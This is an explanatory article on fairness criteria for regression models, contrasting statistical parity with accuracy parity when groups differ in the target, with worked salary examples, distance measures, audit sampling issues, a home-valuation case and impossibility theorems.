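# Statistical Parity and Accuracy Parity in Regression When Groups Differ in the Target

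## Two ways a regression model can treat groups equally

Statistical parity and accuracy parity are two criteria for whether a regression model treats groups of people equally. A regression model predicts a number, such as an applicant's salary, a patient's medical costs or a student's grade. The groups are usually those that anti-discrimination law protects, such as sexes or races. Statistical parity requires the model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Accuracy parity requires the model's errors to be equally large in every group. Group fairness in regression has no universally adopted metric, according to *FairMT* (2025), a paper on training one fair model for several tasks at once.

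A model can meet one criterion but not the other when the target differs between groups. The target, Y, is the number the model has to predict, as recorded in the data. If women have lower salaries than men on average in the data, a model that predicts those salaries well will also give women lower predictions on average, which violates statistical parity. Its errors may still be equally large for both sexes, which would satisfy accuracy parity.

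Much of the literature describes such differences with the term "base rate", which comes from classification, where a model predicts a yes or a no (will this borrower default?). There, a group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome, as in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019). That share determines the whole distribution of a yes/no target, including how much it varies. No single share does this for salaries. Two groups may have different average salaries, or the same average and a different spread, or the same average and spread but a different number of very high earners. For regression, then, a group's base rate is the whole distribution of the target in that group, which for salaries means the proportion of the group that earns at most each amount. The mean and the spread are summaries of this distribution.

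### Best predictions, noise and excess error

Take a population in which group A makes up 80% of people and group B 20%, and a firm that predicts salaries in thousands. For each person the firm knows the contents of a CV, written X, and the group, written S. The best prediction, f*, is the average salary of all people with that CV in that group. No other function of the same inputs has a smaller mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared difference between prediction and target. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, use a salary example of this kind and write the target as

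Y = f*(X, S) + noise,

where the noise averages zero. They also point out that the market salary in the data may itself be discriminatory, so "best" here means closest to the recorded number, whatever produced it.

Suppose the best predictions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) in both groups, with a mean of 60 in group A and 50 in group B. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is 10 in both.

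Noise is the reason that two people with the same CV and the same group still earn different salaries. Its size in a group, measured as a variance, is the MSE that remains there even with the best prediction. Any other model g adds to it. The error of g is Y − g, which equals (Y − f*) plus (f* − g). When one squares this sum and averages over the group, the cross term vanishes, because among people with identical inputs f* − g is a constant and Y − f* averages zero. What remains is

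MSE of g in the group = noise variance + average of (f* − g)².

The last term is the excess error, the error added by moving away from the best prediction. If the noise variance in B is 36 and a model sets every prediction in B 3 below the best one, its MSE there is 36 + 9 = 45. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) note in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* that noise adds the same amount to the error of every model with these inputs, so it doesn't affect which model is best. But the amount of noise depends on the inputs. If a firm also records years of experience, its model may be able to predict part of what was noise.

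Papers measure excess error on different scales. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) defines excess risk as a difference between roots of average errors. With squared error, the model above has an excess risk of √45 − √36, about 0.7, while its excess MSE is 45 − 36 = 9.

### Models that use the group and models that do not

A group-aware model can use group membership as an input, as the best prediction f* does. A group-blind model can use only the other inputs, X. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) call these settings "aware" and "unaware" in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. In the group-blind setting, the best prediction is the average target given X alone, across all groups.

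Suppose people with a certain CV earn 62 on average in group A and 55 in group B, and 80% of them are in A. The best group-aware model predicts 62 for those in A and 55 for those in B. The best group-blind model predicts 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 55 = 60.6 for everyone, which is 1.4 too low for A and 5.6 too high for B. Group-blind models therefore usually have some excess error relative to f*, and the amount differs between groups.

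How blind a model is to the group depends on how much its inputs reveal about the group. If a CV lists a women's college or a gendered club, the model can partly infer sex from it. Generali Lince and colleagues treat the group-aware setting as the special case in which the inputs determine the group completely.

The law is a common reason to withhold group membership from a model. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) write in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that, in the United States, lawyers commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding separate lending models for separate groups, and that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages separate models in hiring. Chzhen and colleagues assume that the model sees the group, while Zhao withholds it.

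### Statistical parity, strong and weak

In its strong form, statistical parity holds when, for every level t, the same proportion of each group receives a prediction of at most t. It is also called demographic parity or independence, because the prediction is statistically independent of the group, so knowing a person's prediction tells you nothing about which group they belong to. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, state it in terms of thresholds. For example, if salary predictions satisfy parity, an employer who interviews everyone whose predicted salary exceeds some cut-off will interview the same proportion of A as of B, wherever the cut-off lies.

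The weak form requires only equal means. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) explains that the strong form implies the weak form, but not the reverse. For example, if predictions are normally distributed with mean 58 in both groups and a standard deviation of 10 in A and 5 in B, the weak form holds, but a cut-off at 70 selects 11.5% of A and 0.8% of B. For a yes/no decision the two forms are equivalent, because equal proportions of "yes" mean equal distributions, so the distinction seldom matters in classification. In regression it matters which form an author means. Zhao uses the strong form and contrasts it with earlier work by Toon Calders and colleagues, who in 2013 measured only the difference in means.

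Neither form of statistical parity involves the target, so an auditor can check either one using only predictions and group labels, before anyone knows what the people actually earn.

### How far apart two distributions are

Papers in this literature often use the Wasserstein distance, W, to measure how far a model is from parity. W measures how far people must move along the salary scale to turn one group's distribution into the other's, when they are paired to keep that movement as small as possible. For numbers on a line, the best pairing is by rank, which matches the lowest prediction in A with the lowest in B, the median with the median, and so on. Suppose two people in A have predictions of 50 and 70, and two in B have predictions of 40 and 60. Pairing them in order gives squared distances of 100 and 100, while pairing 50 with 60 and 70 with 40 gives 100 and 900.

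Let Q_A(u) and Q_B(u) be the predictions at percentile u in groups A and B. W² is the average of (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))² over all percentiles u from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues also use versions that replace the root mean square gap with the average absolute gap or the largest gap at any percentile.

In the salary example the 10th percentile of best predictions is 47.2 in A and 37.2 in B, the median is 60 and 50, and the 90th percentile is 72.8 and 62.8. The gap is 10 at every rank, so W = 10 on all three versions. A formula that Zhao quotes for normal distributions gives the same answer. In one dimension it reduces to

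W² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²,

here 10² + 0² = 100. Applied to the two groups with mean 58 and standard deviations 10 and 5, it gives W = 5, although their means agree. A distance of zero is the strong form of statistical parity.

### Accuracy parity

Accuracy parity compares errors, so it needs the recorded target as well as the predictions. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, define it as equal MSE in the two groups and call the absolute difference between the MSEs the error gap. Their example is a system that forecasts healthcare spending, whose users would not want much larger errors for one demographic group than for another. Fallah and colleagues use the same quantity and call it "equalized loss".

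Zhao instead defines accuracy parity using average absolute error, as *FairMT* does for "error parity". Groups can be equal on one measure and unequal on the other. For example, suppose the noise in one group is +6 or −6 with equal probability, and the noise in another follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 6. The best predictions have an MSE of 36 in both groups, but the average absolute error is 6 in the first and about 4.8 in the second. A claim of accuracy parity therefore means little unless the error measure is specified.

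MSE also ignores the direction of errors. A model that overshoots f* by 3 for everyone in A and undershoots it by 3 for everyone in B adds 9 to each group's MSE, so it satisfies accuracy parity if the noise is equal in both groups. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the prediction is for. Another objection is that a model can achieve parity by raising the error of the better-served group. For that reason, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu propose bounded group loss, which caps the error in each group without requiring the errors to be equal.

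### Calibration, sufficiency and separation

Three more criteria recur in the debate, and each relates the prediction to the target and the group together.

- **Calibration within groups** holds when, among people of one group who receive the same prediction, the average target equals that prediction.
- **Sufficiency** holds when, given the prediction, the target does not depend on the group.
- **Separation**, also known as equalized odds, holds when, given the true target, the prediction does not depend on the group.

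*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) extends independence, separation and sufficiency from classification to continuous targets, where an auditor has to estimate whole densities instead of a few proportions.

The group-aware best prediction is calibrated within groups because it is the average target for people with those inputs. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that a model trained with no fairness constraint also tends towards calibration by group and sufficiency, and tends to violate separation and independence. Group-blind models may not be calibrated within groups. In the CV example, if only that CV leads to a prediction of 60.6, the people who receive that prediction earn 62 on average in A and 55 in B. Benger and Ligett prove that when the data do not fully encode the protected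 attribute, full sufficiency may be impossible. Some pairs of these criteria are also incompatible when base rates differ.

### Two cases

We now add noise to the salary example. The amount of noise in each group determines whether the best model has accuracy parity. In Case 1, the noise variance is 36 in both groups. In Case 2, it is 36 in A and 64 in B. The best predictions are the same in both cases. The variance of the target is the variance of the best predictions, 100, plus the noise variance.

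| | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Mean of target | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of target | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Standard deviation of best predictions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MSE of best predictions (noise) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 64 |
| Root of that MSE | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

In Case 1, the best group-aware model has an MSE of 36 in both A and B, so it satisfies accuracy parity without any intervention. It fails both forms of statistical parity. Its mean prediction is 10 lower in B than in A, W is 10, and a cut-off at 70 selects 15.9% of A and 2.3% of B.

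Case 2 has the same predictions, so statistical parity fails by the same amount. Accuracy parity now fails too, with an error gap of 64 − 36 = 28. The MSE over the whole population is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 64 = 41.6, much closer to A's than to B's because B is small. Unequal noise like this is realistic. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence from lending that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

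Statistical parity fails in both cases for a general reason. The best predictions for a group have the same average as the group's target. If average salaries differ between groups, the average best predictions differ by the same amount, so even the weak form of statistical parity fails. Any model that satisfies the weak form must therefore differ from the best predictor f* in at least one group, which increases its error there.

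The MSE of the best prediction does not depend on the target's mean, so groups with different means can have equal errors. In Case 1, the target's distribution differs between groups, yet the model that minimises overall error has no accuracy gap. This contradicts Chi and colleagues' claim that models which minimise overall error will inevitably show a gap when the distributions differ. Their theorem gives only an upper bound on the error gap, and the bound grows with the distance between the groups' target distributions, so a gap is possible when base rates differ but not inevitable. For classification, Zhao, Coston and colleagues similarly point out that accuracy parity allows a perfect predictor even when base rates differ, whereas statistical parity does not.

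If two groups have different average targets, an accurate model cannot give them equal predictions, but its errors can still be equal. The error gap in Case 2 arises because the inputs predict salaries less well in B. If every salary in B were 10 higher, the best predictions would have the same distribution in both groups, so W would be zero and statistical parity would hold in its strong form, but the error gap would still be 28.

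## Measuring how far a model is from each criterion

An audit of a regression model needs each person's group, the model's prediction and the recorded target. The data should come from people the model was not trained on, because models usually fit their training data better than new cases. The auditor then computes the distance between the groups' targets, the distance between their predictions, and the error gap. No metric is standard in regression, so the auditor also has to state how each of these is measured. *FairMT* lists four measures in common use. Two are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups' predictions and the gap in average absolute error. A third compares predictions separately for people above and below some threshold of the target, and the fourth sorts predictions into bins and applies equalized odds to the bins.

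The distance between the groups' target distributions comes first because it depends only on the data. If it is large, an accurate model cannot come close to statistical parity. This distance is also Zhao's lower bound on the error of a model that satisfies parity.

### Computing the two distances

The Wasserstein distance W pairs the groups' sorted values by rank. If the groups differ in size, each person covers an equal share of their own group's percentile scale. For example, if four people in A have predictions of 48, 56, 62 and 74, and two people in B have predictions of 40 and 60, each person in A covers a quarter of the scale and each person in B covers half.

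| Percentiles | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| 25–50 | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| 50–75 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 75–100 | 74 | 60 | 14 |

The squared differences average 130, so W, the square root of that average, is 11.4. W₁, the average of the absolute differences, is 10.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance uses the same sorted values. It is the largest difference, over all values t, between the proportions of the two groups at or below t. In the example, half of B and none of A is at or below 40, and no other value gives a larger difference, so the KS distance is 0.5. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) explain in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that the KS test compares cumulative distributions, while in one dimension the Wasserstein distance compares quantile functions. On a chart of the two cumulative curves, with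 salary on the horizontal axis, KS is the largest vertical gap between the curves and W₁ is the average horizontal gap.

In Case 1, W is 10 for both the targets and the best predictions, but the KS distance is 0.33 for the targets and 0.38 for the predictions. Noise makes the actual salaries more spread out than the predicted ones, so the same shift of 10 separates the groups less clearly in the targets. An auditor who looked only at KS might conclude that the model had widened the gap between the groups, even though B is still 10 behind A at every rank.

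### What each distance misses

KS has no units and cannot exceed 1. If every prediction in B is 50, KS is 1 whether every prediction in A is 51 or 100. W is 1 in the first case and 50 in the second. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating machine learning in physics, also notes that Wasserstein distances stay meaningful when two distributions do not overlap.

W has the opposite weakness. If a model predicts 51 for everyone in A and 50 for everyone in B, W is only 1, but an employer with a cut-off at 50.5 would interview everyone in A and nobody in B. KS captures this because it equals the largest difference in selection rates that any cut-off can produce. Zhao shows that if the Wasserstein distance between the predictions is at most ε, the KS distance is at most 2√(Cε), where C is the maximum density of the predictions. This bound can be loose. For normal predictions with a standard deviation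 of 10, C is about 0.04, so a Wasserstein distance of 1 guarantees only that KS is at most 0.4. If one group's predictions are simply 1 higher than the other's, the actual KS distance is about 0.04, so it is better to compute both distances than to rely on the bound.

Two groups can have the same mean prediction but very different tails. In the previous section's example, predictions average 58 in both groups but have a standard deviation of 10 in A and 5 in B. KS is only 0.16, and this gap occurs at predicted salaries of about 51 and 65, not far from the middle. At a cut-off of 78, the model selects 2.3% of A and 0.003% of B, so almost everyone selected comes from A, although the two proportions differ by only 0.023. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* objects to comparing averages because groups whose scores differ only in variance can still be harmed. KS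 is also less sensitive to differences in the tails, so Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, use the Anderson-Darling test, which gives the tails more weight. When an auditor knows the cut-off a decision-maker will use, the selection rates at that cut-off are more informative than any distance.

The formula for normal distributions extends to any two distributions, with W² equal to the squared difference in means plus a remainder that comes from differences in spread and shape. In the example above, the means are 60 and 50, so 100 of the 130 comes from the difference in means and 30 from differences in spread and shape. A model whose W² is nearly all remainder satisfies the weak form of statistical parity but fails the strong form.

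Another approach is to train a classifier to guess a person's group from the prediction alone. If statistical parity holds, the classifier can do no better than guessing from the group sizes. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* turns this into a score from 0 (independent) to 1 (the prediction reveals the group). In its simulations, the score was 0.27 when the groups' predictions differed in mean and 0.08 when they differed in variance. However, a low score may mean either that the predictions are fair or that the classifier is poor, and it is hard to tell which.

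### The error measure can decide the verdict

In Case 1 the best model has an RMSE of 6 in both groups. The average salary is 60 in A and 50 in B, so this is 10% of the average in A and 12% in B. The model satisfies accuracy parity when error is measured in thousands, but fails it slightly when error is measured as a percentage of average salary.

Another common measure is R-squared, the share of the target's variance that the model accounts for, which equals 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the target. In Case 1 it is 1 − 36/136 ≈ 0.74 in both groups. If the best predictions in B had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, with the noise unchanged, the MSE in B would still be 36, but the variance of salaries there would be 25 + 36 = 61, and R-squared would fall to about 0.41.

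| Measure | A | B, Case 1 | B, predictions with standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Average absolute error (normal noise) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| RMSE as a share of average salary | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| R-squared | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The errors in the last column are no larger than in the others. Salaries in that version of B vary less, so errors of the same size make it harder to tell a high earner from a low earner. This matters to an employer who wants to rank people within B, but not to someone who only needs each figure to be within 6 of the truth.

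Even when the measures show the same group as worse off, they give different sizes for the gap. In Case 2, the MSE in B is 78% higher than in A (64 against 36), while the RMSE is 33% higher (8 against 6). A percentage disparity is therefore ambiguous unless the auditor names the measure.

The choice of error measure should depend on the consequences of an error. Absolute errors matter when a firm budgets for salaries, while percentage errors matter more when a bank lends a fixed share of a home's value. Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out that percentage errors become very large when the true value is small and are undefined when it is zero, and they suggest dividing the error by the average of the prediction and the true value instead. When several measures are plausible, they advise repeating the analysis with each and reporting all the results.

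### Adding the direction of the errors

Because squared and absolute errors ignore direction, an audit should also include each group's signed average error, which is the average of prediction minus target. For the model that overshoots the best prediction by 3 in A and undershoots it by 3 in B, the signed average errors are +3 and −3, although the MSEs in Case 1 are equal. Each group's MSE is the square of its signed average error plus the variance of its errors, which is 9 + 36 in both groups here. Gursoy and Kakadiaris think that absolute error is rarely the right choice in practice, because over-prediction and under-prediction usually have different consequences. If a model sets men's credit limits too high and women's too low by the same amount, men gain from its errors and women lose.

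The signed error also connects the three parts of the audit, because the difference between the groups' signed errors always equals the gap in their average predictions minus the gap in their average targets. In the earlier CV example, the group-blind model gives both groups the same prediction while their average salaries differ by 7, so its signed errors, −1.4 in A and +5.6 in B, also differ by 7.

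A signed average of zero is not enough either, since large errors in opposite directions cancel. Gursoy and Kakadiaris audited five models that forecast weekly new COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021. They compared signed percentage errors in 2,494 counties with an above-average share of non-Hispanic white residents and 648 other counties. The ensemble model, which combined the forecasts of several teams, under-predicted cases by 10% on average in the whiter counties and by 6% in the others. Its errors were more scattered in the other counties, with a standard deviation of 36% against 33%. For the Johns Hopkins model, the standard deviation was 112% in the other counties and 59% in the whiter ones. So the whiter counties had the larger average bias and the other counties had the less consistent forecasts, a pattern that neither kind of measure would have shown alone.

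### Sampling error and small groups

An auditor's samples from two groups differ by chance even when the populations do not. Because a distance cannot be negative, these chance differences do not average out to zero. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018) discuss in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* how the Wasserstein distance between two samples from the same distribution shrinks towards zero as the samples grow, typically in proportion to 1/√n for numbers on a line. If predictions in both groups follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, W₁ will average about 1 in samples of 800 and 200 people, and about 3 in samples of 80 and 20.

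To test whether a measured distance could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the group labels thousands of times, recompute the distance each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. For KS, the auditor can also use standard tables. With samples of 80 and 20, a KS distance must be about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level, which is only slightly below the true distance of 0.38 in Case 1. The Wasserstein distance has no such universal table because, as *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) notes, its distribution when the groups do not differ depends on the distribution of the data.

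A significance test, however, does not measure how large a difference is. Gursoy and Kakadiaris call a system fair if the test finds no significant difference between the groups' errors. With few people, almost any model would pass. With the 44,000 or more forecasts per model in their COVID-19 audit, all five models failed, though Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe most of the differences in variance as small and possibly inconsequential. Each county also appears in the data many times, and if its errors are correlated from week to week, the data contain less independent evidence than their size suggests.

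del Barrio and colleagues offer two better tools. One is a confidence interval for the distance. In Case 1, with 800 people in A and 200 in B, their formula gives a 95% interval for W of roughly 8.3 to 11.4. The formula requires that the two distributions really differ, so it does not work for a model at or very near parity. The other is a test that reverses the burden of proof: the auditor sets a tolerable distance, and the data have to show that the true distance is below it. With a small sample, a model then fails by default.

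The usual method for the error gap is the bootstrap. The auditor draws people with replacement from each group until the new samples are as large as the originals, recomputes the gap, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In Case 2, where the true gap in MSE is 28, this interval would typically run from about 15 to 41 with 800 and 200 people, if the noise is normal. With 80 and 20 people it would run from about −13 to 69, so the auditor could not rule out equal errors. In Case 1, where the true gap is zero, samples of 80 and 20 would show an average absolute gap of about 10. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the corresponding point for classification, that a subgroup of a few people may give no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the measured disparity.

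The problem grows with the number of groups, for example when an auditor combines race, sex and age. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the common summaries of disparity across many groups are too high on average. For the variance between groups, the excess is the average squared sampling error of the groups' scores. If ten groups of 20 people all had a true MSE of 36, the measured variance between groups would be about 130, a standard deviation of about 11.

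Sampling error inflates the measured variance between groups, and the ordinary bootstrap does not fix this because resampling adds a second layer of the same error. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of the 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals contained zero, but 99.7% did after they subtracted both layers of sampling error. On census income data, the same correction removed seemingly certain disparities by race and by age in how often a classifier recognised high earners. They worked with classifiers, but their formula for the excess variance also applies to average errors in regression.

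Sampling error also limits what an auditor can conclude from the distance between targets. Zhao's finite-sample version of the lower bound concerns models that satisfy statistical parity. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average absolute errors of the two groups add up to at least

measured W₁ between the targets − (2c + √(2 log(2/δ))) / √n,

where n is the sample size, c is a constant whose value Zhao does not give, and targets lie between −1 and 1. Suppose salaries run from 0 to 200 thousand, so that one unit is 100 thousand and the W₁ of 10 in Case 1 becomes 0.1. With 1,000 people and δ = 0.05, the term with the logarithm alone subtracts 0.086. At most 1.4 thousand of the original 10 remains, and possibly nothing once c comes in. With 100,000 people, the same term subtracts less than 1 thousand. The bound is therefore of little use to an auditor with a small sample,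 even when the measured distance itself is fairly precise.

### Automated home valuations

Automated valuation models estimate the price of a house from its characteristics and from recent sales nearby. Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, compared one vendor's estimates with sale prices in counties around Atlanta and Memphis. They classed neighbourhoods by whether a majority of households were Black or white, and left out those with neither majority. The main analysis covers 62,609 sales of single-family homes in 2018. The two groups differed widely in the target, with an average home value of $127,756 in majority-Black neighbourhoods and $329,443 in majority-white ones.

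The three error measures gave three different answers:

- **Signed dollar error** did not differ systematically between the two kinds of neighbourhood. It was close to zero in majority-Black neighbourhoods in Atlanta and slightly negative in Memphis.
- **Absolute dollar error** was smaller in majority-Black neighbourhoods in both areas, except in Atlanta from 2002 to 2004.
- **Absolute percentage error** averaged 36.3% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 13.8% in majority-white ones.

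Differences in house prices account for the reversal. An error of $20,000 is 16% of the average home value in the majority-Black neighbourhoods and 6% in the majority-white ones. The appropriate measure depends on who bears the error. For a household whose wealth is mostly its home, or a lender who sets a loan as a share of the home's value, the percentage is more relevant.

Zhu and colleagues then ran a series of regressions, each adding more controls, to measure how much of the percentage gap remains among similar homes.

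| Controls | Extra percentage error in majority-Black neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| County only | 21.0 points |
| + home value | 4.8 points |
| + variation in property ages and values within the neighbourhood | 4.0 points |
| + distressed sales, gentrification, income, number of households, turnover | 3.6 points |
| + exterior condition of the property | 3.5 points |

Because their data did not fit the assumptions of linear regression well, they also trained a machine learning model to predict the percentage error. Switching the neighbourhood's majority from Black to white in that model, with everything else unchanged, lowered the predicted error by 5.0 points.

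Accuracy parity has no controls, so the relevant figure for an auditor who uses percentage error is the gap of more than 20 points. The figure of 3.5 measures whether the model values otherwise similar homes less accurately in Black neighbourhoods. Controlling for home value also calls for caution. Zhu and colleagues attribute low values in these neighbourhoods partly to historic discrimination, so controlling for value removes some of what a fairness audit might be looking for. The sale price is also the denominator of the percentage error, so a house that happens to sell for a low price has a larger percentage error for that reason alone.

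Veros, a company that tested its own valuation model in 50 Chicago ZIP codes, found no link between the size of the errors and the racial composition of the area, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Reena Agrawal, a co-author, attributed the contrast with the Urban Institute's findings to the use of different models. The results may also differ because Veros used median errors, while Zhu and colleagues used averages. In Zhu and colleagues' majority-Black neighbourhoods, the standard deviation of the percentage error was 58%, well above the average of 36.3%. That suggests a minority of very large errors, which raise an average but barely affect a median.

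Fu, Huang, Mehta and colleagues, in *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, found that the property site Zillow's valuation model was systematically more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. But according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a press release on the same study, low-income neighbourhoods gained the most from the estimates, even though these were sometimes less accurate there.

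## What the impossibility results rule out when the target is continuous

Several theorems state that no model can satisfy certain pairs of fairness criteria when base rates differ between groups. The best known concern a yes/no target, but the conflict first came up for test scores and college grades, which are numbers. Some theorems apply to a continuous target unchanged, while others need extra conditions, without which a model can satisfy both criteria. The theorems cover statistical parity, calibration, sufficiency and separation, but not accuracy parity, which follows different rules.

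### Four definitions of a fair test

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, researchers began to ask whether standardised tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions of test fairness that followed. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if a single regression line, fitted to everyone, predicts that group's later grades consistently too high or too low. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of this bias, although larger studies later found that the SAT over-predicted the grades of Black students. Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from one group. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed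 to be the same in each group.

In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed these ideas as correlations among the group (coded 0 or 1), the test score and the target. Each definition fixes how strongly the score may correlate with the group. Suppose the target has a correlation of 0.3 with the group and 0.6 with the score.

| Definition of a fair test | Required correlation of group and score | Value here | Modern relative |
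|---|---|---|---|
| Among people with equal scores, group and target do not correlate (Cleary) | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.5 | Sufficiency |
| The score correlates with the group as strongly as the target does (Thorndike) | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| Among people with equal targets, group and score do not correlate | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 | Separation |
| Group and score do not correlate | 0 | 0 | Statistical parity |

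The values 0.5 and 0.18 come from the formula for a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after accounting for a third. The partial correlation between group and target given the score is zero when the group-score correlation is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The partial correlation between group and score given the target is zero when the group-score correlation is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

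A test has only one correlation with the group, so here it can satisfy at most one definition. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions require the same correlation only if the test predicts the target perfectly or the target does not correlate with the group. The gap between the required correlations grows as the test predicts the target less well. If the target's correlation with the group is 0.3 and its correlation with the score is 0.4, Cleary's definition requires a group-score correlation of 0.75, while the definition related to separation requires 0.12. If the score-target correlation falls to 0.25, Cleary's definition requires 1.2, which is impossible. Under Cleary's definition, the errors made in predicting the target from the score do not correlate with the group. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this property to the definition related to separation, but by the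 formula it belongs to Cleary's.

At least one institution has applied statistical parity to continuous scores. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began converting each test-taker's score into a percentile within their ethnic group, which gives every group the same distribution of scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice.

Darlington's result is based on correlations, which capture only linear relationships, so it does not settle what happens to the full criteria when the target is continuous. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that his criteria match the modern ones exactly only if group, score and target are jointly normal, which is impossible when the group label has only two values.

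### COMPAS and the theorems for a yes/no target

Interest in the conflict revived in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant in a US court is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had misclassified Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that about the same proportion of Black and white defendants in the higher-risk category were rearrested. ProPublica was checking part of separation, while Northpointe was checking part of sufficiency. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, associate separation with the viewpoint of the people being scored, and sufficiency with that of the decision-maker, who knows the score but not yet the outcome.

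Two theorems showed that no model could have satisfied both sides. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a risk score can have all three of these properties only if the groups' base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly: calibration within groups, equal average scores for both groups' reoffenders, and equal average scores for both groups' non-reoffenders. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no predictions.

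Chouldechova's result follows from counting. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in the first group and 300 in the second. In both groups the model flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 300 reoffenders, so it must flag 500 people in all, which means it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders (40%). In the second group it flags 180 reoffenders and 300 people in all, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders (17%). These false-alarm rates differ because the groups reoffend at different rates.

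The theorems rule out perfect agreement, but they do not give the size of the violations. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for that. It applies to a score that is calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. Let D_sep be a weighted sum of the differences in average score between the groups among people with the same outcome, and D_cal a weighted sum of the differences in average outcome among people with the same score. The weights are largest where there are many people and both groups are well represented. For a yes/no target,

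D_sep + D_cal = MSE × (group 1's share of the positives − group 1's share of the negatives).

If two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% and 30%, group 1 makes up 62.5% of the positives and 41.7% of the negatives. With an MSE of 0.2, the right-hand side is then about 0.042. If the score is calibrated within groups, D_cal is zero, so D_sep must be about 0.042. The weights in D_sep add up to 0.24, so people in group 1 get scores about 0.17 higher, on average, than people in group 2 with the same outcome. Halving the MSE would halve this gap. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to increase the total, because they made the model less accurate.

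### Why each pair conflicts for a yes/no target

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives short impossibility proofs for all three pairs of statistical parity, separation and sufficiency. Let the base rates p_A and p_B differ, and let h(s) be the proportion of positives among people with score s.

Statistical parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when the groups' base rates differ. Under sufficiency, h is the same function in both groups, and its average over a group's members is that group's base rate. Under statistical parity, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. If both held, h would have the same average in each group, so the base rates would be equal.

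Only a useless score satisfies statistical parity and separation. Let F₁(t) be the proportion of positives with a score of at most t, and F₀(t) the same proportion of negatives. Under separation both are the same in each group. The proportion of group A with a score of at most t is then p_A F₁(t) + (1 − p_A) F₀(t), and for group B one replaces p_A with p_B. Statistical parity makes the two expressions equal, which leaves

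(p_A − p_B)(F₁(t) − F₀(t)) = 0.

Since the base rates differ, F₁ and F₀ must be equal at every t, so positives and negatives receive the same scores.

When base rates differ between groups, separation and sufficiency together allow only a perfect score. Let h₁ be the average of h among positives and h₀ the average among negatives. Each group's base rate p equals p h₁ + (1 − p) h₀, with the same h₁ and h₀ in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other gives p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(h₁ − h₀), so h₁ − h₀ = 1. Because h is a proportion, h₁ must be 1 and h₀ must be 0, so no score occurs among both positives and negatives.

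The last two proofs depend on the fact that a yes/no target can differ between groups only in its base rate, so they do not carry over to continuous targets.

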